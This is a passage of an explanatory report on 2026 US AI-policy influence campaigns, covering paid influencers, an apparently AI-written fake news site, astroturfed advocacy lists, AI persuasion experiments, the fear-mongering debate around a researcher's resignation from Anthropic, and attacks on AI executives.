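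Three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI. People who worry about AI could evidently hire the same influencers, though few seem to have done so. The attacks on OpenAI also make it unlikely that a single client paid for all the promotion, since OpenAI's president is one of Leading the Future's biggest donors. Urban Legend appears to have many clients whose aims sometimes conflict.

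Someone had apparently paid for several of the articles too. The website Trending Politics had filed four of its five articles in these campaigns under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells ads in the form of editorials, ran an unsigned piece praising the chip sales, and Urban Legend created its first link to the piece within two and a half hours of publication. A reader could therefore see a favorite influencer recommend what looked like an independent article without learning that someone had probably paid for both the recommendation and the article.

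Urban Legend declined to comment. It appeared to change its redirect system after The Midas Project contacted it, according to Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*. That looks like an attempt to hide the links, although the company might also have changed the system because outsiders had learned how to read it. Cybernews notes that there is no conclusive link between Nvidia and the campaigns, but it also says that two "dark-money groups" paid for all of them, which is more than Dowdell had found.

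TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* puts the influencers' combined following at about 14 million. The real audience was probably much smaller, because that total counts people once for each influencer they follow, and most followers don't see any given post. Both outlets retold Dowdell's investigation. He published the data behind it, so other researchers can check the links.

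### Half a million supporters at about a dollar each

Build American AI recruited ordinary people as well as influencers, and in early 2026 it claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates. Many appear to be real people, but the group seems to have found most of them through advertising. Transformer calculated from Google and Meta data that ads asking people for their contact details had cost $500,000 to $600,000 by the beginning of March and had drawn 10 million to 12 million views. That is roughly a dollar a name. Leading the Future's leaders later said the list had close to a million names.

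The problem is the word "grassroots" and what the group told people in its ads, not the advertising itself. In some ads, the group asked people to help "beat China" and keep AI jobs at home. One ad read "Congress must act now", and another was an appeal to support Trump's call for a national standard. Someone worried about AI could easily have signed up thinking she was asking for tougher rules. The group's template letter for supporters to send to legislators reads "let's clear away unnecessary regulations". In other ads, the group openly opposed "state-by-state AI rules", so some people on the list presumably knew what they were joining, though no one outside the group can say how many.

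The list is useful to the industry even if most of the people on it never do anything more. The approach seems to be modeled on Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit created by the crypto exchange Coinbase. It graded candidates on crypto policy, set up local chapters whose members wrote to and called Congress, and made at least four visits to the Capitol. Few of its members became effective organizers. But crypto's lobbyists, who had previously been representing a few executives, could now talk about the "crypto voter", and politicians who dismissed the lobbyists risked seeming to dismiss their own constituents. AI companies need such voters even more, because both parties' supporters resent the influence of technology billionaires.

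Brad Carson of Public First, the rival network, called the list "vaporware", meaning software that is announced but never delivered. He has an interest in saying so. Transformer pointed out that his group describes its work as a fight against "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor at the time was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion. Build American AI and Leading the Future did not answer Transformer's questions about the list.

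## Proving who is behind a campaign and whether it worked

The investigations into fake reporters, sockpuppets and paid influencers provide good evidence that someone deceived the public, weaker evidence of who did it, and still weaker evidence of who paid for it or ordered it. People who retell the findings often fail to separate these claims. In April 2026 Johnston wrote that the super PAC Leading the Future "may be using" The Wire by Acutus, a website whose reporter was apparently software. In early May the Tech Oversight Project (2026) announced that Johnston's group had exposed the super PAC as "behind a fake news site". Neither Johnston's evidence nor the super PAC's reply supports a claim that strong.

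Investigators can establish that a campaign is deceptive without knowing who is behind it. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes sites that targeted key House races before the midterms and whose origin was still unknown a few days before the vote. The sites favored Democrats, which suggests where to look first, but this doesn't identify who ran them because many people wanted Democrats to win.

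### From shared phrases to payment records

A clue is strong if it would be unlikely to appear when the suspicion is wrong. Shared talking points are weak evidence of a paid campaign, because activists often copy their allies without being paid. Two of the influencers who attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act even made the same typo, but the Daily Caller News Foundation found no direct evidence linking the posts to a paid campaign.

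Timing is usually a little better as evidence, depending on how many other events could have matched. The account "Doomers are dumb" appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers, but in a busy year of AI politics, almost any date falls within ten days of some relevant event. The account and its supposed enemy, "Jonathan Doomer", also started posting about AI on the same day, which is harder to attribute to chance. That connects the two accounts to each other, but not to a sponsor.

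Technical traces range from weak to nearly conclusive, and a case from outside AI policy shows how they can lead to better evidence. In the spring of 2026, several super PACs with names such as Lead Left spent millions of dollars in Democratic primaries, apparently to help the weaker candidates. An early clue was a link in the code of Lead Left's website to WinRed, a fundraising service for Republicans, according to IBTimes UK's *A McCarthy-Linked Nonprofit Quietly Bankrolled 'Liberal' Pop-Up PACs* (2026). Reporters also traced Lead Left's address to a mailbox at a Staples store in Tallahassee. Of the about 48,500 political committees that have filed with federal regulators since 2016, only two others used that address, and both had ties to a firm founded by the treasurer of the House Republicans' main super PAC, according to Popular Information's *The money behind a network of sham “progressive”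 super PACs*.

Payment records showed in June who had funded four of these committees. Jaeger calculates from the filings, in *Filings reveal full scope of GOP meddling in Democratic primaries*, that all their money, $6.97 million, came from a Republican group called Conservative Americans PAC. That group had received all its money for the election cycle from the American Prosperity Alliance, a 501(c)(4) group with undisclosed donors, so the original source of the money is unknown. The filings also came too late to inform voters in several of the primaries. A spokesperson for Conservative Americans PAC then defended the tactic, saying that Republicans "would be stupid not to take advantage" of a divided opposition.

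The early clues pointed the right way in this case. That doesn't show that such clues usually do, because journalists rarely write a follow-up about a suspicion that is never confirmed.

Some sponsors are much easier to find. One Nation, a nonprofit allied with Senate Republicans, runs at least six sites that pose as local news. Its name appears as the payer on their Facebook ads, and one site, the Alaska Navigator, discloses One Nation's ownership in faint type at the bottom of the page, according to Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites*. The Los Angeles Times' *Mystery Ohio news site boosting Ramaswamy’s Amy Acton ad tied to California* (2026) reports that Meta's advertising data shows a California nonprofit managing the accounts of the Buckeye Bulletin, an anonymous Ohio site. In both cases a single record connects the site to an organization, but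 Johnston had no such record for Acutus and had to link several pieces of evidence.

### What the AI detector proved

The first part of the case against Acutus is very strong. Pangram, the detector Johnston used, classed about 65 of the site's 94 articles (69 percent) as entirely AI-generated. Detectors sometimes flag human writing by mistake. If people wrote all 94 articles, which is the most generous assumption for Acutus, the expected number of false flags is 94 times the rate at which Pangram makes this mistake.

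| Share of human articles wrongly flagged | Expected false flags among 94 | Flags left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 65 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 64 |
| 5% | 4.7 | 60 |

Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 5 percent of human-written articles, far more than its maker claims, only about five of the 65 flags would be false alarms. All 65 would be false only if it wrongly flagged more than two-thirds of human-written articles.

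This calculation assumes the detector's errors are independent. If the site's writers had all used a stiff wire-service style that confuses the detector, it might have misjudged dozens of articles for the same reason. But the site's code also included a button for generating story drafts, which is evidence that does not depend on a detector.

Pangram also flagged the email from "Michael Chen", the supposed reporter. At a 5 percent error rate, an advocate who tested 100 emails from real journalists would wrongly suspect about five of them. The flag on this one email was a good reason to look further, but would have been poor evidence by itself.

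Using AI to draft articles isn't necessarily deceptive either, since a news site can disclose it. Acutus deceived people by inventing a reporter and advertising "independent reporting".

### Why the sponsor is less certain

To get from the site to the super PAC, Johnston had to go through the public relations firm Novus and a company on its client list, Targeted Victory, whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. The following probabilities are invented, but they show what happens to confidence along such a chain:

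1. Novus ran the site: 90 percent.
2. If so, it produced the articles about AI for Targeted Victory and not for another client or for its own reasons: 60 percent.
3. If so, Targeted Victory ordered them for Leading the Future and not for another of its own clients: 70 percent.

The chain holds only if every link does, so its probability is the product of theirs, 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38. The chain can therefore be probably wrong even when each link is more likely than not to be right. Even if every link were 80 percent likely, the chain would be only 51 percent likely. The deception is still almost certain because it doesn't depend on any of these links.

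Multiplying the probabilities can also make a suspicion look weaker than it is. The 38 percent covers only the route through Targeted Victory, but Leading the Future might have reached Acutus another way, for instance by hiring Novus directly. Some clues also support several links. Novus's head, Patrick Hynes, regularly shared messages that matched Leading the Future's, which makes it more likely both that the AI articles were political work and that the super PAC was the client.

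Leading the Future admitted that one of its vendors had apparently used Acutus. This admission is stronger evidence than any further clue could have been, because a super PAC has no reason to invent an embarrassing connection to a fake news site. It is therefore close to certain that one of its vendors used Acutus, however one interprets Novus's client list.

The statement doesn't confirm the rest of Johnston's chain, because Leading the Future did not name the vendor. The vendor might also have used the site for a different client. Leading the Future denied knowing about the platform, but that denial deserves less weight than the admission because it served the super PAC's interests. Plagiarism Today argues that layers of consultants and agencies exist partly to give clients "plausible deniability", but those layers can also keep a client from knowing what its contractors do. An invoice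 describing the work, or an email approving it, would settle whether Leading the Future knew.

Official investigators can demand those documents. New York's attorney general did so after the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favoring some traffic. Her report, *Fake Comments* (2021), found that a campaign funded by the broadband industry had produced more than 8 million fake comments supporting repeal. Marketing firms hired to recruit supporters had fabricated people's consent. She found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, so proof that a sponsor paid for a campaign doesn't always prove that it ordered the deception.

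Admissions need checking as well. In August 2026, Median Strategies, a little-known polling firm, confessed to faking surveys in two major races. One fake survey put a candidate for governor of Wisconsin 23 points ahead in her primary. The firm called this a "short-term social experiment" on misinformation, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). The confession is believable because it ruined the firm's reputation. The explanation is much less believable because it makes the fraud sound public-spirited, and it doesn't rule out that somebody paid for the polls. An admission about another organization's conduct is even weaker evidence. The head of Build American AI named OpenAI as a funder in a text message, but OpenAI denies it.

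### Whether the audience changes its mind

Even a thoroughly dishonest campaign may have no effect. Several large experiments have measured how well AI persuades people, and their results look contradictory at first.

The most impressive results come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about a non-political topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence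 for professional canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity.

The AI seems to have beaten the debaters by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and only tied with them. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were bad at telling them apart. These results suggest that AI could help someone spread false claims about an AI safety bill.

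Most of the effect faded, however, within the time a legislature can easily take over a bill. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These participants knew they were in a discussion and had agreed to take part. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to a covert campaign. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert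 persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The two studies are consistent if the hard part is getting people to pay attention. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that chatbots also beat ordinary campaign ads in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, but survey participants don't scroll past the messages. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a midterm campaign whose chatbots texted voters. Only 1.7 percent replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three in every thousand of those texted.

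Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. He notes that Republicans bought about 90 percent of the AI-generated ads in the midterms, yet polls in key races still underestimated Democrats by about four points. But Republicans might have done even worse without the ads. He also doubts that the sockpuppets who defended Nvidia changed anyone's mind, and he seems right about ordinary readers. But the accounts may have had a different purpose, since many replied to legislators, whose staff might mistake them for voters.

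A site with hardly any readers can also have an effect through chatbots' answers. Huo found that ChatGPT's answers drew on the fake local news sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Acutus's operators had set up the site so that AI companies could copy its content. Researchers could test whether that worked by asking chatbots about AI bills and checking whether the answers repeat the site's claims.

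### Whether legislators notice

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists then both at Cornell, ran the best-known experiment on legislators. In 2020 they sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 state legislators, some written by people and some by GPT-3, an early language model. The emails took positions on issues such as guns, schools and health care. The response rate was less than two percentage points lower for the AI-written emails than for the others, according to *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023).

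This finding is now mostly of historical interest. Current models write far better than GPT-3, so an aide would find it even harder to identify a machine-written letter by style alone, but aides also have much more reason to be suspicious than they did in 2020. A reply is also weak evidence of influence, because an office can answer every letter politely and still ignore them all when the bill comes up.

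A campaign may do better to recruit real constituents than to invent them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI can have sizable effects on what people do politically. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that effects on opinions and on actions can be unrelated, so a message that changes many minds may not generate many phone calls.

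### Whether the campaign killed the bill

A bill's failure after a campaign against it doesn't show that the campaign worked, because most bills fail anyway. State legislators enacted only about 12 percent of the AI-related bills introduced in 2025. Both sides also have a reason to credit the campaign, since the bill's opponents want to look powerful and its supporters want someone to blame.

Lobbyists don't choose bills at random. A bill's failure is better evidence that they made a difference if they concentrate on bills that would otherwise pass, and worse evidence if they join fights against bills that are already failing. The order of events can rule out some explanations but can't prove one. Utah's House had set aside HB 286 before the White House sent its memo, so the memo can't have caused that decision. The broadband industry's fake comments preceded the repeal of net neutrality,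 but the FCC's Republican chairman had announced his plan to repeal the rules before most of the comments arrived, and his party had the votes.

The effect of election spending is also hard to prove. Lead Left spent about $293,000 against John Cavanaugh, a Nebraska Democrat who lost his primary by about 1,100 votes. The ads could have decided the race, since about 550 people switching to his opponent would account for the margin. But Lead Left also spent nearly $1 million to help Maureen Galindo in Texas, and she lost by roughly 20 points. Citing only the Nebraska race would make the group seem formidable. Alex Bores's defeat is hard to interpret too, because he was never the favorite and his allies outspent Leading the Future.

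Better evidence would come from the people who made the decision. The Louisiana senator, for example, said he had dropped his bill partly because of the threat to federal funding. Other better evidence would be a vote count that changed after a lobbyist's visit, an aide's memo citing an Acutus article, or a legislator repeating a false claim in a hearing and then voting against the bill. Amendments can also show influence if they use wording that a campaign proposed and nobody else had asked for.

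An experiment would be more reliable. A group could pick half the members of a legislature at random, run ads only in their districts, and compare their votes with everyone else's. But campaigns have little reason to publish the results, particularly if the ads were covert or didn't work. The comparison would also understate the effect if legislators in the other districts saw the ads and became nervous, which is the aim of a campaign meant as a warning.

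## Fear-mongering, a charge made by both sides

Opponents of AI safety bills say that advocates frighten legislators into passing them. Advocates make much the same charge about warnings that regulation will ruin startups or give China the lead in AI. Both sides tend to treat the charge as obvious and seldom define it.

### What counts as fear-mongering

Fear-mongering is raising more alarm than the speaker's evidence supports in order to gain something. A smoke-alarm salesman is fear-mongering if he tells customers that their wiring will probably catch fire this year when he hasn't looked at it. He is not fear-mongering if he says only that house fires kill people, because that is true. A neighbor who panics over a barbecue is exaggerating the danger, but she is not fear-mongering because she isn't trying to gain anything.

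Whether a warning is fear-mongering depends on the evidence the speaker had at the time, because a sincere warning can prove wrong. If someone carefully estimates a 10 percent chance of a disaster, the disaster probably won't happen, but that doesn't mean she exaggerated. It is fairer to ask whether she gave reasons, whether she separated what she had seen from what she expected, and whether others with the same information agree.

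Motive is harder to judge, since almost everyone in this debate gains something from being believed. Self-interest is therefore a weaker sign of insincerity than saying something different in private, repeating a claim after a correction, or dropping a warning once it starts to lose the speaker money. Someone who loses money by giving a warning is probably sincere, though sincere people exaggerate too. Some critics also blame alarm about AI for violence, but even if they are right, the evidence may still have supported the warnings.

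### The accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry or its biggest companies shape the rules for their own benefit. *Follow the Power*, a column by the political writer Alexander Muse (Amuse on X), makes the most careful case for this view and defends what Sacks said on the *All-In* podcast in September 2026.

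Muse argues that a company already in a valuable market can afford hundreds of compliance lawyers, while a competitor in a garage can't. A licensing rule would therefore protect the big company despite costing it money. In his September essay, which urged the industry to slow down, Amodei proposed that the leading companies coordinate their pace and that regulation bind any developer unwilling to join. He also discussed a government waiver of antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

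Open-source developers might fare worst. A company can't recall or monitor a model once others have downloaded it, so a rule that required either would exclude every open model. "The ultimate target is open source," Sacks said. Amodei says he opposes a blanket ban, but Muse replies that the effect of the standards matters more than whether they are called a ban.

This is a serious argument, and it doesn't require anyone to be lying. Muse grants that many of the researchers are probably sincere. But the argument can't establish fear-mongering, because a rule could entrench Anthropic even if the danger were real. It also fits some proposals much better than others. The main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to large developers, so they burden Anthropic and spare small startups. A federal license, or an agreement among the leading companies about the pace of development, could well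 work as Muse fears.

Advocates reply that the warnings came before the business. The Verge notes that OpenAI began with dire warnings about the technology, and that its co-founder Elon Musk called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of civilization" in 2017. Nobody was selling chatbots to hundreds of millions of people then. This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear to protect a market, but poor evidence about how they use it now. Musk later signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and then launched xAI.

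The blogger thezvi adds that companies wanting to spread fear would let their employees talk. He says the labs, especially Anthropic, discourage current staff from discussing extinction risk, so the most worried people resign in order to speak. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, is a major exception. While working there, he publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. But according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he also said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, which a company using fear as a sales pitch would hardly want its staff to say.

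Trump's "hoax" remark of September 2026 is a stronger claim than Sacks's, because calling something a hoax implies that the people spreading it don't believe it. That is hard to believe of Hubinger, or of the more than 1,000 lab employees who had asked the government in July to help pace AI development. Trump may have meant only that the fears are exaggerated, which is a reasonable position to argue.

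### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Much of this argument centered on Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who announced on X on September 8, 2026, that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". His account had almost no history, yet the thread drew more than 100 million views within days and eventually more than 170 million. Jan Leike's announcement of his very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million.

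His critics thought those numbers looked manufactured. Lichtenberg offers two other explanations. The public had turned against data centers earlier in the year, so Coxon had a much more receptive audience than Leike. Popular claims also become more popular because people find a claim more plausible when they keep hearing it, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". True and false warnings can both spread this way, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show that he was right or that somebody arranged it.

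The advance press coverage is better evidence of planning. Muse reports that The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive at 7:46 p.m. Eastern, 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and The Daily Wire also says the story appeared just before 8. Somebody had therefore briefed the Journal beforehand. That is an ordinary way to announce a resignation, and Coxon could have briefed the paper with one email.

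Three professional advocates then shared the thread within 15 minutes, according to Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits. They were Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Muse doubts that all three noticed a dormant account's thread by chance on a Tuesday night, and he is probably right. Coxon has said he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, some of whom quickly amplified him, according to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Journal profile reprinted by Hindustan Times.

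Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley, later reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with Coxon. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, Pirate Wires cited two unnamed people and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on September 9. The firm's clients include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately answered Pirate Wires' questions.

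The report is awkward for Coxon because that same day, when Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with "any third parties" on his whistleblowing and coming out, he replied, "Not at all." He later gave The Washington Post a narrower denial, saying he hadn't worked with any organization to promote the announcement before he posted it. In the blog post *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, Althouse (2026) picks out "work", "organizations" and "before" as possible loopholes.

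An email sent the day after the thread is consistent with the narrower denial. But RedState, a conservative site hostile to Coxon, says the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, who heads Yudkowsky's institute, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If so, the firm probably knew about the announcement beforehand, though someone other than Coxon could have told it. The broad denial is harder to defend. If Pirate Wires' sources are right, "Not at all" was misleading, although Coxon might have thought Baier was asking only about his decision to quit, or the firm might have offered him for interviews before he agreed.

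None of this shows that anyone else wrote his warning or that he didn't believe it, since many sincere people hire publicists. Sacks went further and suggested that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already planning his exit. The evidence is that Coxon held a fellowship in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for political technology, and the next year received a scholarship of about $20,000 from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Muse, who otherwise defends Sacks, concedes that these facts "fit either story".

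AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a more moderate case in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon belonged to effective altruism before he trained a large model. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and part of it treats AI as the leading threat to humanity. Its career advisers have long urged people to join AI labs and change them from within. On Goertzel's account, Coxon had formed his conclusions before he joined a lab, though his alarm "seems heartfelt".

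The Journal's profile partly supports Goertzel, since Coxon read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a founding text of these fears, while at school. But the profile doesn't fit the theory of a planted activist well. At OpenAI, Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage that gives models most of their abilities, and colleagues didn't know him as a campaigner. A friend tried to talk him out of working on pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed.

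Coxon's finances offer modest evidence of his sincerity. He told Axios that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested (became his to keep). Jordan Schachtel, an adviser to the pro-AI group Innovation Council Action, disputes this, saying he was there for less than two months, according to Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026). On either account, he gave up stock he would have received by staying, and he has no Anthropic shares that could gain value from a capture scheme. But he still holds equity in OpenAI, which might benefit from the same rules. He also says in an interview reprinted by The Bhutanese that he hopes to do public communication work like that of the AI Futures Project, and fame would help with that.

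Sacks's best point concerns what Coxon revealed, which included no hidden incident or secret document. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, Coxon answered, "No, not yet." He himself rejects the label "whistleblower". He offered a forecast about competitive pressure and a claim that his colleagues, the people building AI, sincerely think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

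The second of these can be checked, and the evidence supports it only in part. Hubinger and two other safety researchers backed Coxon, and one of them, Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic a couple of weeks earlier, called the account "broadly accurate". But Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years, while "the end of the decade" is only about four years away. Coxon's wording also suggests a consensus among AI developers. The July letter doesn't show one, because an engineer can want the government to help pace AI without expecting AI to kill everyone. Coxon seems to have stated a real and fairly common fear too broadly, but there is no good evidence that he did so for gain.

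### Who pays the advocates

Critics also say that groups presenting themselves as a broad coalition depend on a few rich people. There is a good deal of truth in this. Muse cites the 2025 grant recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn. They include $516,000 for Encode and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Tallinn also led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, in which Moskovitz took part. (Muse lists another $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, although the advocate who shared Coxon's thread works for the AI Policy Network.)

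The charge extends to journalism. Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026), a partisan article, says that Transformer, the newsletter that called on Nvidia's Jensen Huang to resign in November, belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose main funder is Moskovitz's philanthropy, Coefficient Giving. Tarbell also gave $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a podcast made with NPR that spent five of its first 11 episodes on Huang's affair with an alleged Chinese spy. One host said the affair might be the most significant intelligence operation since the Cold War. The Journal later reported that the woman's links to Chinese intelligence might be only circumstantial, and Nvidia's board brought Huang back.

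That remark seems more alarming than the evidence justified, although the host did say "might" and was relying on reporting that seemed stronger at the time. Nothing suggests that Moskovitz or Tarbell asked for it. Transformer discloses its funders on its ethics page, and readers should keep that funding in mind when they weigh its investigations of Leading the Future.

Shared funding affects how much weight several voices deserve together, though it doesn't make their claims false. If three groups with the same backer issue the same warning, a legislator has heard less than three independent opinions, because funders tend to choose people who already agree with them. But Muse admits that no document shows Tallinn directing anybody's post. The case against Leading the Future over the fake news site Acutus has a similar gap, so anyone who wants proof of instructions in one case should want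 it in the other.

The coalition is also broader than its donors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a joint statement on AI whose signatories included labor unions and a conservative think tank. Advocates can fairly cite these allies as supporters of company accountability, but not as people who expect extinction, because they don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. The industry's side pays influencers, and advocates also fund content. The same article reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 projects to develop AI safety content and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

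### The industry's warnings about startups and China

Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project made the same accusation of coordination against the accusers. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), he collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted the attacks on safety advocates into nine types, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine types spiked right after Coxon resigned. Many of the loudest accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or pro-AI political groups, although some had no known link to the industry.

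Johnston's method can't show that anyone organized the posts. He searched for accounts that pushed these arguments, so he was bound to find some, and angry people with no connection to each other would also have posted more after the biggest AI story of the year. He concedes that safety groups are also well funded and trying hard to spread their message. His evidence does show that many of the people complaining about a funded campaign had a financial or political interest of their own.

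The definition of fear-mongering also applies to these groups' warnings. After June 2024, claims by Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, that SB 1047 directly burdened small ones went beyond the text of the bill. That meets the first half of the definition, but the second half remains unproved because the firm may have believed its reading of the bill. Muse's fear of federal licensing has better support, since licensing could keep small companies out.

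The warning about China combines the claim that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous with the claim that a particular law would allow it. Many people on both sides accept the first, including Anthropic's leaders. (Coxon complained to Axios of what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of China" being used to justify pushing ahead.) Whether the second is true depends on the law. A pause on advanced AI, which Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, would slow American developers by design, so anyone who supports it has to explain what China would do in the meantime.

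A duty to publish a safety plan and report accidents is very different. It is hard to see how reports and fines on the RAISE Act's scale could make the United States lose its lead, as Leading the Future warned. The network later endorsed an amended version that still requires incident reports. Its donors also stood to gain from lighter rules. The warning comes closer to fear-mongering than most of the examples, but nobody has shown that the network did not believe it.

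The Trump administration's conduct is harder to interpret. Trump has argued that "whoever wins AI wins", yet his administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Defenders of such sales say they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That view is coherent, but someone who thought the race was so close that having to file an incident report could decide it would presumably be more cautious about selling chips to China.

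Some legislators have begun to question whether there is an AI race with China. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI in September 2026, one senator predicted that China's government would run into the same problems and stop, so "we're not really in a race", according to an attendee's notes quoted by thezvi. Another senator said that China "isn't concerned with human life". Both were guessing about a foreign government's intentions, which is not a safe basis for a law.

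## Violence and threats of violence

A few people in disputes over AI have used violence. The best-documented targets are AI executives and a local official who backed a data center. No comparable violence against legislators who sponsor AI safety bills is on record.

### The attacks of April 2026

At about 12:45 a.m. on April 6, 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis City-County Council member Ron Gibson's home. He and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside, and neither was hurt. The shooter left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS", according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. Gibson had supported a proposed data center in the city. Police believed the shooting was an "isolated, targeted incident", and the FBI joined the investigation, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Indy police, FBI investigating shots fired at City-County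 Council member's home*. There is no known report of an arrest, so the note is the only public evidence of a motive.

Four days later, prosecutors say, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It briefly set a gate on fire. Within an hour, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. He had a jug of kerosene when police arrested him there. Neither incident injured anyone.

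Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges including attempted murder and attempted arson, which carry 19 years to life, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces up to 20 years on a federal explosives charge and up to 10 for possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs under federal law. His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19 (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment instead of a trial, but Ward said after the July court session that she was not pursuing it for now.

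Police also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is a reason to find her, but it is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

On April 15 a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and showed a guard an envelope marked with the name of a senior executive. He said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The Wall Street Journal, which saw records of the incident, reported it in July. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. It is unclear from the man's words whether he was making a threat or believed he was passing one on.

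Other cases have a looser connection to AI. In June the FBI said it had disrupted a plot to attack a UFC fight at the White House with explosive drones. *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), by the Soufan Center, a nonprofit that studies extremism, lists data centers' water use among the motives. But *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) reports only that one suspect had allegedly been in contact with a group whose grievances included this one.

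### Threats against bill sponsors and safety advocates

As of early December 2026, no violent threat against a sponsor of an AI safety bill, or against a campaigner for one, was publicly known. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, had good reason to publicize any such threat during his congressional race. In an article for The Nation that June, Bores (2026) asked whether having a say over AI meant accepting "political destruction". The phrase fairly describes an $8 million advertising campaign, but not a physical threat.

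The lack of public reports doesn't prove that no official has been threatened over AI safety regulation. Officials don't announce every threat, and a message that says only "you're dead" doesn't show which bill provoked it. On present evidence, though, the people who have faced physical danger are mainly those who build AI or approve data centers.

### How often officials face threats

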